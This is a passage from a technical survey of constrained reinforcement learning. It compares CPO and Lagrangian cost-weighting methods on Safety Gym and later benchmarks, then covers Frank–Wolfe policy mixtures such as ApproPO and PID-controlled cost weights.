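Safety Gym has three robots. Point has one control for turning and one for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with 12 controls in total. In the Goal task the robot travels to a series of target areas, in Button it presses a series of highlighted buttons, and in Push it moves a box to a target.

The hazards are fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, moving objects called gremlins, and circles on the floor that the robot must not enter. A step with unsafe contact has a cost of 1, whatever the robot touches. Each of the nine combinations of robot and task has two constrained levels, and the second has more hazards. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

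Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has an undiscounted cost limit of 25, so a policy may spend 2.5 per cent of its steps in unsafe contact. Ray and colleagues measured the final policy's average return and average cost, as well as the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of training steps. A cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit.

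Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms: PPO and TRPO, which ignore cost; PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which add a learned cost weight; and CPO. They trained agents for 10 million steps on the Point and Car robots and 100 million on Doggo, with three random seeds each. They left out safety layers, which they warn can be sensitive to how a designer parameterises the robot's actions.

The table gives each score as a ratio to PPO's score on the same task, because rewards and costs differ in scale between tasks. For the final cost C, the ratio uses only the excess over the limit of 25, max(0, C − 25)/(C_PPO − 25), where C_PPO is PPO's final cost. The figures are averages over all 18 tasks.

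| Algorithm | Final return | Final excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO broke the limit on nearly every task and removed only about 40 per cent of PPO's excess cost, while the learned weights removed 97 to 98 per cent. CPO's higher return is not an advantage here, because exceeding the limit makes reward easier to earn. Ray and colleagues rank every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it.

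The small excesses over the cost limit with learned weights may be mostly noise. In the formula, runs that end below the limit of 25 do not offset runs that end above it, so a method whose cost fluctuates around the limit still scores above zero.

The learned weights showed a more serious weakness on Doggo, where PPO-Lagrangian reached 0 per cent of PPO's return and TRPO-Lagrangian 5 per cent. Both met the limit without learning the task. CPO reached 55 per cent, but its excess cost was slightly larger than PPO's. On the Point tasks, by contrast, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57 per cent of PPO's return with about 1 per cent of PPO's excess cost.

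### Why the 2017 result did not hold

Ray and colleagues state that the outcome contradicts the 2017 paper, and they infer that the new tasks are harder than earlier ones. They attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors but did not test this explanation, for instance by shrinking the trust region. The explanation is also incomplete, because the Lagrangian methods rely on approximations too.

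A likely reason for the difference is that a learned weight accumulates past violations. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and every CPO update is calculated to reach it but produces a policy with a cost of 35. The next update is calculated to remove the excess of 10, but the cost ends at 35 again. A learned weight would keep rising while the measured cost stayed above 25, so a constant error could not keep the policy over the limit indefinitely.

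The 2019 version of CPO also lacked the cost shaping that had helped it stay within the limit in 2017, which could account for part of the reversal. The settings could also have contributed, since Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and caution that better performance may be possible.

Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, showed that CPO can meet cost limits without cost shaping. The benchmark combines four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and an ant) with four tasks. Circle and Gather come from the CPO paper, Reach resembles Safety Gym's Goal, and Run rewards a robot for moving fast between two boundaries under a speed limit. According to the published scores, CPO met the cost limit on 13 of the 16 robot-task combinations. Of the other three, it exceeded the limit by 21 per cent on one and by 5 per cent or less on two.

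Gronauer attributes CPO's staying closer to the cost limit to gradually reducing the random noise in the robot's actions during training, and notes that CPO had exceeded the limit in Safety Gym with constant noise. But the tasks also differed, and Gronauer tried trust regions δ of 0.0001 to 0.001, at most a tenth of the 0.01 used in the 2017 experiments. CPO's prediction error shrinks roughly in proportion to δ, so the smaller trust regions alone should have brought CPO closer to the limit.

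### Learned weights against CPO on other tasks

On Gronauer's tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit as often as CPO and usually earned more reward. It had the best result of the four constrained methods on 10 of the 16 tasks. PDO, the primal-dual baseline from the 2017 paper, learns a cost weight as TRPO-Lagrangian does, but its cost ended at 3.6 to 5.7 times the limit on three of the four Run tasks, where cost rises sharply after a few updates.

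In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), Ji, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym on newer software and added robots and tasks, including tasks with a speed limit. They also released SafePO, a library of 16 constrained algorithms. *OmniSafe* (2023) describes a larger modular framework that supports distributed training, and many later comparisons use its algorithms.

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tests OmniSafe's algorithms on industrial planning problems such as managing stock, scheduling maintenance and running power generators. An optimisation solver can find the best possible reward in the deterministic versions, so the benchmark also measures how far each algorithm falls short of it. Only five of the eight environments had at least one algorithm that came within 35 per cent of the optimum with a violation below 25.

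The table compares CPO with TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses the same kind of trust region but learns its cost weight. It shows each method's average return relative to an unconstrained algorithm (TRPO for Gronauer, PPO for Ji and colleagues) and the number of tasks on which it met the limit.

| Source | Tasks | CPO return | CPO within limit | TRPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
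| Gronauer | 16 | 0.35 | 13 | 0.48 | 13 |
| Ji and colleagues, navigation | 20 | 0.67 | 8 | 0.64 | 8 |
| Ji and colleagues, speed limits | 6 | 0.54 | 6 | 0.57 | 4 |
| *SafeOR-Gym* | 8 | – | 4 | – | 5 |

The large gap in Safety Gym does not reappear in any row. On the navigation tasks, which include several from Safety Gym, the two methods are nearly equal on both measures. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on 14 of those 20 tasks, but its return was only 0.36. TRPO-Lagrangian has a clearer lead in *SafeOR-Gym* when reward and violation are considered together. No other algorithm had both a higher reward and a lower violation than TRPO-Lagrangian in seven of the eight environments, while the same was true of CPO in only one.

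Implementations of the same algorithm can differ as much as different algorithms do. Ji and colleagues ran CPO in three code bases. On the task where a humanoid must run below a speed limit, CPO earned 0.71 of PPO's return in their own code base, 0.05 in OpenAI's and 0.36 in Gronauer's. All eight constrained methods in their own library scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on this task.

One part of the Safety Gym result held across the three code bases. On all four navigation tasks in this test, CPO exceeded the limit, by 10 to 265 per cent, and TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost than CPO. This may not hold on other tasks, because across all 20 navigation tasks in Ji and colleagues' own library, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost than CPO on 11 and a higher cost on 8.

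Baseline results also vary in papers that propose new algorithms. In *SteinGate* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the cost limit, while CPO ended close to or above it. Such results are weaker evidence about the baselines, because researchers have less reason to tune them than their own method.

The evidence contradicts the 2017 finding that CPO controls cost better than a learned weight, but it does not show that a learned weight is generally better at controlling cost.

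### A larger comparison in 2026

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Their simulator runs on a graphics processor, which let them train for 500 million steps per run, 50 times as many as Safety Gym used for Point and Car, with ten seeds. They did not include CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian. The method most similar to CPO in the comparison is FOCOPS, which solves a similar trust-region problem with simpler gradient steps.

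PPO-Lagrangian was safe, meaning it kept the cost below the limit of 25, in 96 per cent of the 24 combinations of task and level. FOCOPS was safe in 83 per cent and P3O, which raises a penalty when the cost exceeds the limit, in 71 per cent. But PPO-Lagrangian had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two combinations, compared with six for FOCOPS and eight for P3O. A fixed cost weight of 1 was safe in 88 per cent of the tasks at the easiest level but only 25 per cent at the hardest, which supports adjusting the weight to the task.

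These counts depend on a strict cut-off. On the easiest Point Goal task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and counted as unsafe, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at 24.9 and counted as safe. An idle robot also counts as safe. On the humanoid task with the loosest speed limit, FOCOPS met the cost limit with a reward of 228, less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's 2,443.

### Tuning and random seeds

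*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if one algorithm is tuned extensively and another runs with default settings, the comparison "measures tuning effort as much as algorithm quality". For example, in experiments by Tomilin and colleagues, FOCOPS earned a reward of 50 on the Point Push task with default settings, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 25. Lowering PPO's clipping range ε, a setting unrelated to the constraint, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward to 81 and reversed the ranking, with almost no change in cost.

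Gronauer tried nine settings per task for each constrained method and reported the best. No configuration met the limits consistently on all tasks. Giving each method the same number of tries makes the comparison fairer, but choosing the best of nine by final score also favours lucky runs, unless fresh runs confirm the choice. Tomilin and colleagues found cost less sensitive to the settings. In their sweeps on Point Goal and Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in nearly every configuration. Their longer training may explain this, because it gives a cost weight more time to settle.

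Tomilin and colleagues also trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level to see how many seeds a reliable comparison needs. They measured the half-width of the 95 per cent confidence interval as a share of the average score. It was about 90 per cent with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five, and fell slowly as more seeds were added. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar scores.

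Safety Gym used three seeds and Gronauer four, so their results on single tasks are uncertain, though averages over many tasks are more reliable. Repeating a run can also change its outcome. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports five pairs of repeated training runs in which returns differed by up to 47 per cent. In four of the pairs, one run had more than twice the cost of the other in at least one training epoch.

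### Violations during training

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmarks compare only the final policies. Gronauer did so deliberately, reasoning that violations in a simulator do no harm if the robot receives only the finished policy. None of the algorithms in that study avoided violations throughout training.

Safety Gym's cost rate includes violations during training but can hide swings in cost. A method that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25. Tomilin and colleagues instead average only the excess over the limit and divide it by the limit:

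cumulative violation = average over training of max(C − d, 0)/d.

The alternating method scores 0.5 on this measure, and the steady one scores 0. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds measures of how often a method breaks the limit and how quickly it returns below it.

The ranking of methods depends on the measure used. Of the four methods for which Tomilin and colleagues reported cumulative violation, P3O learned fastest on average but had the largest violation on seven of the eight tasks. On the humanoid speed task, its average excess over the cost limit during training was larger than the limit itself, although it met the limit at the end. Ji and colleagues also found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung further above and below the limit than CPO's, a difference that the final averages do not show.

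### Rare costly episodes and limits near zero

All these benchmarks measure safety mainly by average cost, so a policy that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode looks the same in their tables as one that incurs 250 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the others. Averaging over tasks also hides failures. TRPO-Lagrangian's mean cost across Ji and colleagues' six speed-limit tasks was 0.98 times the limit, but on the humanoid task alone it was 2.38 times.

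Results at the usual limit of 25 are also weak evidence of how a method would perform in applications that tolerate almost no violations. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to each, but lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. This is expected if the policies are close to optimal, because the best achievable return is a concave function of the limit.

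Gronauer's Gather tasks have a cost limit of 0.2, or one bomb in five episodes on average. CPO met the limit with all four robots, while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it by 9 per cent with the ball and 35 per cent with the car. Rare costs provide little information for adjusting a learned weight. When the limit is zero, even one accidental contact raises the weight permanently, because the measured cost is never negative and so the usual update cannot lower it.

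*SB-TRPO* (2025) tested such hard constraints on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. PPO-Lagrangian often ended with poor reward, poor safety or both. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian were safer on some of the harder tasks, but their rewards were often very low and mostly negative. No method, including the one the paper proposes, came close to perfect safety on those tasks.

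## Frank–Wolfe methods that mix several policies, from 2019

CPO and the cost-weighting methods normally return the last policy from training, so the result depends on when training stops. In the two-action example, the learned weight kept switching the agent between always safe and always risky, and only the average over each cycle of five rounds was optimal. Storing those five policies and drawing one at random for each episode would therefore have been optimal. Around 2019, researchers began to design algorithms that build such a mixture. Some are full Frank–Wolfe methods, with a fixed convex set and partial steps.

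### Policies as points

Let z(π) be the vector of policy π's expected reward and costs. With a single cost, the vector has two entries, so each policy is a point in the plane. A mixture that runs π₁ in a fraction w of episodes and π₂ in the rest has the vector w z(π₁) + (1 − w) z(π₂). Mixtures therefore fill in the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex set that contains them. This also holds for neural network policies, because mixing averages their results without changing their network weights.

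The designer states the goal as a convex target set Ω, such as all vectors with a reward of at least 1.8 and a cost of at most 0.4. The task is then to find the mixture whose vector x minimises

F(x) = ½ dist(x, Ω)²,

where dist is the straight-line distance to the nearest point of Ω. If y is that nearest point, the gradient of F is x − y. A Frank–Wolfe step needs the point z of the hull that minimises (x − y)·z, and a linear function over a hull is always smallest at one of the original points. The linear oracle therefore only has to find a single policy. If the current mixture earns u too little reward and incurs v too much cost, that policy maximises the expected sum of

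u r(s, a) − v c(s, a),

which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a weighted reward.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Policy Efficient Reduction Approach to Convex Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derive this reduction and point out that it allows value-based methods such as Q-learning to be used on constrained problems. These methods pick the highest-valued action in each state, so on their own they cannot randomise in fixed proportions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent plays rock, paper, scissors against a random opponent and must win at least a ninth of all rounds with each of the three moves, so it has to play each move exactly a third of the time. An equal mixture of "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" achieves this, which no single deterministic policy can.

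These methods use Frank–Wolfe because a program cannot project onto a hull whose shape is not known in advance. Frank–Wolfe is usually attractive because its oracle takes less computation than a projection, but here the oracle takes by far the most computation, since every call is a full training run.

### Four steps in the two-action example

The table shows the method's steps starting from the safe policy, with the target set above and the usual step sizes ηₖ = 2/(k + 2). Rewards and costs are averages per step, and p is the share of episodes in which the agent always plays risky.

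| Step k | p before | Reward, cost | Distance from target | Oracle returns | ηₖ | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | reward 0.8 too low | risky | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3, 1 | cost 0.6 too high | safe | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.67, 0.33 | reward 0.13 too low | risky | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2.33, 0.67 | cost 0.27 too high | safe | 2/5 | 0.4 |

At p = 0.4 the distance is zero and the method stops. It has stored four policies, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, although only two of them are distinct. The distance reaches exactly zero by coincidence, because p must be a multiple of 0.1 after four steps and 0.4 happens to be one. The distance doubles in the third step, so it does not always shrink.

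The program could have chosen better weights without collecting more episodes. It already has the vectors of both policies, so it can calculate which mixture of them lies nearest the target. This calculation, called a line search, reaches 0.4 in the first step of this example. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) uses a line search to set the weight of each new policy.

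### Guessing the reward target

The reduction solves a feasibility problem, in which any policy that meets the stated requirements is a solution. The goal in a CMDP is instead to get the highest reward possible within the cost limit, and the designer does not know that reward beforehand.

If the target is too low, the method can stop at the target even when the cost limit allows a higher reward. With a reward target of 1.5, any p from 0.25 to 0.4 is a solution. If the target is too high, the result can break the cost limit, because missing reward and excess cost count equally in the distance. With a reward target of 2, the nearest mixture has p = 0.48, a reward of 1.96 and a cost of 0.48. The result then also depends on the units. Measuring cost in units a tenth the size makes every cost figure ten times larger and moves the nearest mixture to p ≈ 0.404.

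The usual remedy is a binary search over the reward target. In the example, the reward lies between 1 and 3, so eight halvings locate the best value to within 0.01. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that turning a feasibility algorithm into a CMDP solver in this general way adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of samples. In practice, this factor multiplies the work of a procedure that already consists of many training runs.

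### ApproPO

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) solves the feasibility problem as a game. Its algorithm is called ApproPO, for approachability-based policy optimization. The name refers to David Blackwell's 1956 work on how a player in a repeated game can steer average payoffs into a chosen set.

The derivation starts with a target set that is a cone, meaning that it contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. The distance from x to such a set equals the largest value of λ·x over a fixed set Λ. This set contains every vector λ of length at most 1 for which λ·y ≤ 0 at all points y of the target. Minimising the distance thus becomes a game in which one player picks a policy to make λ·z small and the other picks λ to make it large. In round t,

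πₜ = a policy that maximises the reward −λₜ·z,

λₜ₊₁ = the projection of λₜ + η z(πₜ) onto Λ.

After T rounds, the program returns an equally weighted mixture of the T policies. If the target set is not a cone, Miryoosefi and colleagues add one constant entry to every vector, which turns the target into a cone but slightly weakens the guarantee.

The second line closely resembles the primal-dual update, since the entry of λ that belongs to a cost rises when the latest policy costs too much. ApproPO differs in having a weight for the reward target as well, in limiting the length of λ, and in returning the average of all its policies. That average comes with a guarantee that the last iterate of a primal-dual method lacks. If ε₀ is the oracle's error, ε₁ the error in estimating z, and B the largest length of a single step's measurements, the mixture's distance from the target exceeds the smallest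 possible distance by at most

(B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, the first term is about 100/√T. Reducing it to 1, or 0.01 per step, takes 10,000 rounds, each with its own training run. The bound is pessimistic, like other worst-case bounds of this type. Miryoosefi and colleagues save work in two ways. The oracle may stop as soon as its policy's weighted reward is no longer negative, which is enough when only feasibility matters. The program also caches earlier policies and their vectors. Before starting a new run, it multiplies the cached vectors by the new λ to check whether one of those policies already does well enough. If none does, training resumes from the best of them. Every stage of a binary search can use the same cache.

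The experiments used a small version of the Mars rover grid on which Tessler and colleagues had tested RCPO. The rover had to keep its discounted probability of hitting a rock at or below 0.2. Averaged over 25 runs, ApproPO met this limit and reached a reward similar to RCPO's after a similar number of steps, about 8,000. However, its reward target of −0.17 was slightly below the reward RCPO had already achieved. The comparison therefore shows that ApproPO can reach a reward known to be attainable, but not how long it would take to search for the best reward.

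A second test also required the rover to spread out its visits, which RCPO cannot enforce. The vector of visit frequencies had to lie within 0.12 of an even distribution over the cells in the upper right of the grid. This lengthened λ from 2 entries to 66 without changing the algorithm. ApproPO again met the limits, and its route covered more of the grid. The approach's clearest advantage over weighting a few costs is that it can impose any convex requirement on expected measurements.

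### Keeping only a few policies

Storing a mixture of T neural networks takes T times the memory of storing one. This was not a problem for the rover, because each network had only 8,704 parameters. A network with a billion parameters at two bytes each takes 2 gigabytes, so a mixture of a hundred would take 200 gigabytes.

Cai and colleagues address this problem. Their plain Frank–Wolfe version works as in the table above and also stores one policy per step. Their improved version adapts a method that Philip Wolfe published in 1976 for finding the point of a polytope nearest the origin. It keeps a short list of active policies, and each round has four steps:

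1. Find the point y of the target set nearest to the current mixture's vector.
2. Call the oracle and add the new policy to the list.
3. Find the point nearest to y on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the active vectors. If this point needs only positive weights, adopt them.
4. Otherwise, move from the current weights towards the new ones until some weight reaches zero, delete that policy and repeat step 3.

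With m measurements, the list never needs more than m + 1 policies, and Cai and colleagues prove that some problems need all m + 1. Their example has a single state and m + 1 actions. Each of the first m actions adds 1 to a different measurement, and the last action adds nothing. If the target is the point where every measurement equals 1/(2m), the agent has to play the last action half the time and divide the other half equally among the rest. This target lies inside the hull. A policy with the highest reward within its cost limits lies on the hull's edge, where m policies are enough. This is why two policies suffice in the two-action example.

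Starting from the safe policy, the method gives the risky policy a share of 0.32 in that example, then 0.384, then 0.3968, approaching 0.4. The error shrinks fivefold per round, and the list never holds more than two different policies. The method doesn't reach 0.4 immediately because it holds the target point y fixed during each round, although y depends on the mixture. It calls the oracle in each of these rounds even though the oracle only returns the risky policy again.

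Let Q be the greatest length of any policy's vector. After t rounds, F is at most 16Q²/(t + 2) above its minimum. This is the same rate as ApproPO's 1/√T bound, because ApproPO bounds the distance itself and F is half the squared distance. For the plain version, the general Frank–Wolfe bound, with L = 1 and a diameter of at most 2Q, gives 8Q²/(t + 2), so keeping the shorter list doubles the bound. Cai and colleagues also assume an exact oracle, while ApproPO's theorem allows for errors.

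In the experiments, an agent crossed a grid in which the shortest route led through a risky region. On average, it could take at most 11 steps in total and at most 0.5 risky steps. One deterministic route takes 12 steps and avoids the region, and another takes 10 steps, one of them risky. An equal mixture of the two meets both limits exactly.

Cai and colleagues ran the test with three oracles: tabular Q-learning, an actor-critic network, and a deep Q-network that learned only from 200,000 recorded transitions. Their method ended closer to the target than ApproPO with all three. With the actor-critic, over 50 runs, it stored about two policies throughout, roughly a tenth as many as ApproPO, and ApproPO's cache did not eliminate this difference. With Q-learning, progress stalled for about 100 rounds while the stored policies stayed the same. The paper reports errors only as curves. ApproPO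 used settings from its original paper, which came from a different grid, so the memory difference is firmer evidence than the accuracy difference.

### Goals that no fixed reward can express

The same approach can optimise any smooth concave function of the occupancy measure, not only the distance to a target set. The first prominent example had no cost limit. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) wanted an agent to visit all states as evenly as possible before it receives any task. They measured evenness by the entropy of the state frequencies d(s), which is highest when all frequencies are equal.

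In each round, the program estimates d(s), the fraction of time the current mixture of policies spends in each state s. It then trains a new policy, using the gradient of the entropy as the reward, and adds that policy to the mixture with a small weight η. Apart from a constant, the reward for state s is about −log d(s). The reward is 4.6 for a state where the mixture spends 1 per cent of its time and 0.7 for one where it spends half, so the new policy learns to visit states that the mixture rarely visits.

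If the objective is already smooth, the required number of training runs grows only slightly faster than 1/ε, where ε is the accepted shortfall, and does not depend on the number of states. But entropy is not smooth near zero, and the smoothed version that Hazan and colleagues use makes the required number of runs depend on the number of states. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, their bound is about 25 million runs.

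Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, unify this algorithm, ApproPO and CMDPs by rewriting the objective as a game between a policy player and a reward player. If the reward player always chooses the rewards that would have been best against the average of all earlier policies, those rewards are the gradient at that average, and the game is a Frank–Wolfe method with equal weights, as in maximum-entropy exploration. If the reward player takes gradient steps instead, the game works like ApproPO.

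Zahavy and colleagues also prove that a fixed reward cannot always replace the sequence of changing ones. Every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but a goal such as maximum entropy may not have one.

Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002, also moves a fraction of the way from the current policy to a new one, and Vieillard and colleagues linked it to Frank–Wolfe in 2019. But it mixes the action probabilities in each state instead of drawing one policy per episode. Because return is not concave in those probabilities, *A Boosting Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, by Brukhim, Hazan and Singh, uses a version of Frank–Wolfe for non-concave objectives. This method comes close to the best return only under extra conditions, chiefly that the training episodes cover the states a good policy visits. With an accurate supervised learner as its oracle,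 it needs on the order of 1/ε³ samples, compared with 1/ε⁴ for conservative policy iteration. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* applies the Frank–Wolfe step to single actions, for a different purpose.

### What the oracle adds to the bill

Oracle errors limit the final accuracy but do not accumulate. In the analysis by Hazan and colleagues, each step multiplies the earlier shortfall by 1 − η and adds at most η times the oracle's error ε₁, so the errors contribute at most ε₁ to the shortfall in the long run. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces concavity with a weaker condition, under which the true shortfall may be up to ν times the Frank–Wolfe gap, and the oracle's error may also be multiplied by up to ν.

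These bounds assume that the error is known to be small. Deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee this, and the outer loop cannot distinguish a run that settles on a poor policy from one that has found the best policy.

Later rounds of the outer loop also need more accurate solutions. To come within ε of the optimum in K = 1/ε rounds, Zahavy and colleagues solve round k to an accuracy of 1/k. That takes about k² samples for round k, so all K rounds together take on the order of K³, or 1/ε³. If the reward-setting player learns more slowly, the total rises to 1/ε⁴. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem needs about 1/ε² samples, so at ε = 0.01 the outer loop multiplies the number of samples by roughly 100, or by 10,000 with the slower player.

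Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, remove this penalty for problems whose transition probabilities have a known linear structure. Their algorithm takes one policy-gradient step per round instead of solving each round's problem. One version collects fresh episodes for every policy and needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes. Another reuses old episodes and needs only on the order of 1/ε², up to an error that depends on the class of policies.

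But the guarantee still applies to an equal mixture of all the policies the algorithm produces. The second version collects one episode per policy, so its mixture contains as many policies as episodes. The method handles cost limits only by penalizing violations. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends work on such objectives to cases where designers are unsure which objective function is right.

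Two other recent methods work without storing a collection of separately trained policies. *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) uses a single, continually learning actor-critic to steer long-run averages towards a target set. *Policy learning under constraint* (2026) optimizes a primary outcome while controlling an adverse event. It applies Frank–Wolfe to a cost-weighted objective over a convex set of functions, so averaging produces a single function, from which it derives one policy.

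### Averages that hide a broken limit

A mixture can meet a limit on average while one of its policies breaks that limit every time. In the grid experiment by Cai and colleagues, neither route meets both requirements, because one always takes one step too many and the other always has twice the permitted number of risky steps. In the two-action example, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 40, the best mixture has a discounted cost of 100 in 40 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest.

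In a small problem, the designer can reduce this spread by replacing the mixture with a stationary policy that has the same occupancy measure. Such a policy always exists, and a program can compute it by division, as with the linear program. In the example, this policy plays risky with probability 0.4 at every step. Its average cost is also 40, but the standard deviation falls from 49 to about 3.5. For neural networks, the frequencies needed for the division are hard to estimate. The replacement also doesn't reduce the spread where a single choice decides the whole episode. In the grid, for example, a coin toss at the fork leads to the same two routes.

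Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation*, encountered the problem in a simulated warehouse. Their program selects which storage containers human and robot stations should consolidate. It maximises the number of containers emptied per hour under four limits, including one on the human stations' workload. A deep Q-network is the oracle, and gradient steps adjust the cost weights.

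The averaged mixture came closer to meeting the limits, as the theory predicts, while the weights and the single policies kept oscillating. In tests with 20 random seeds, however, some single policies regularly met all four limits. The table compares one of these with two baselines. Slack is the unused part of a limit, and negative slack means the limit was violated.

| Policy | Containers emptied per hour | Slack, human stations | Slack, robot stations | Meets all limits |
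|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy from the game | 20.52 | 83.21 | 258.23 | yes |
| Random actions | 9.19 | −32.99 | 571.01 | no |
| No limits | 61.81 | −563.23 | 743.68 | no |

The single policy leaves slack on every limit, so some mixture would do better on average. Running the unlimited policy in one episode out of eight and the single policy in the rest would empty about 25.7 containers per hour and, going by the reported figures, still meet all four limits on average. But this mixture would badly overload the human stations in the episodes that run the unlimited policy, so a warehouse manager might well prefer the single policy despite its lower average.

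Sengupta and colleagues call this effect error cancellation. They propose counting only the excess over a limit, so that slack in one round cannot offset a violation in another. In the two-action example, the weighted objective becomes 1 + 2p − λ max(0, p − 0.4). For every λ above 2, its only maximum is at p = 0.4, so the weight no longer has to be exact. They prove that at least one round of the modified game comes close to the game's optimal value, and that a program can find such a round by testing each one.

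The change makes the oracle's task harder, because the objective is no longer linear in the occupancy measure and an ordinary training run cannot maximise it. Sengupta and colleagues solve it with another Frank–Wolfe loop inside each round, whose result may itself be a mixture. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also uses Frank–Wolfe for the inner problem of a method whose guarantee does not let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Both approaches prevent cancellation between rounds of training but not between the episodes of a randomised policy, because the limit still applies to an expected cost.

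## Repairs to the cost weight and the trust-region step, from 2020

A designer who wants one policy instead of a mixture needs a training method that does not swing back and forth across the cost limit. Since 2020, researchers have worked on two faults. The first is that a learned cost weight reacts late, so the cost overshoots the limit and then oscillates around it. The second is that CPO's trust-region step has no solution when the policy is too far over the limit, and the recovery step that replaces it ignores reward. Nearly every repair adds a new setting, so it may only give the designer something else to tune.

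### The cost weight as a feedback controller

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat training as a control problem. The measured cost is the output, the limit d is the target, and the cost weight λ is the control input. The usual primal-dual update is then an integral controller, which makes λ proportional to the sum of past excesses, so λ reacts late.

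Their method adds a proportional and a derivative term, which gives it the name PID. After each round, with C for the latest cost and C′ for the one before, the program computes

I ← max{0, I + C − d},

λ = max{0, K_I I + K_P (C − d) + K_D max{0, C − C′}}.

The proportional term responds to the current excess and falls to zero when the excess does. The derivative term responds only to rising cost, even when the cost is below the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero restores the ordinary update.

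To see why the proportional term helps, suppose that the policy's weights θ follow the gradient continuously. While λ is positive they then obey

θ″ + (A + K_P ∇C∇Cᵀ) θ′ + K_I (C − d) ∇C = 0,

where primes on θ denote time derivatives and A = λ∇²C − ∇²J depends on the curvature of cost and return. This is the equation of a mass on a spring, with the bracket as friction. The matrix ∇C∇Cᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so a positive K_P can only add friction.

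In the two-action example, reward and cost are both linear in p, so A is zero and nothing damps the motion. Suppose that p rises by 0.1(2 − λ) per round and K_I is 0.1. Treating rounds as continuous time gives

p″ + 0.1 K_P p′ + 0.01 (p − 0.4) = 0.

With K_P = 0, p oscillates around 0.4 indefinitely, with a period of about 63 rounds. With K_P = 1, each swing is 16 per cent as large as the one before, and with K_P = 2 the oscillation disappears.

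Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks. On the second level of Doggo Goal, with a cost limit of 50, a K_P of 0.25 or 1 reduced most oscillations to the noise level whenever K_I was above 0.0001. Returns stayed high for K_I below 0.1, so the usable range of K_I covered about three orders of magnitude. Without the proportional term, a large K_I also removed the oscillations, but it made the weight jump between extremes and lowered the return. On another Doggo task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. The paper shows the effect on overshoot only as curves and gives no percentages.

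They also addressed the dependence on reward scale. Multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, ‖∇J‖/‖∇C‖, gives λ the same meaning whatever the units of reward. With this factor, training on Point Goal proceeded almost identically when they multiplied or divided all rewards by 10. The factor adds no new setting to tune, apart from some smoothing.

The PID terms have more settings: K_P, K_D, a smoothing factor for each, and the delay over which the program measures the rise in cost (15 updates in the experiments). Later tests suggest that these settings matter. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On Car Goal, the mean safety cost during training was 13.7 with PID, 16.7 with TRPO-Lagrangian and 16.8 with CPO, but the worst 1 per cent of episodes had a cost of at least 83 with PID, compared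 with 64 with TRPO-Lagrangian and 73 with CPO.

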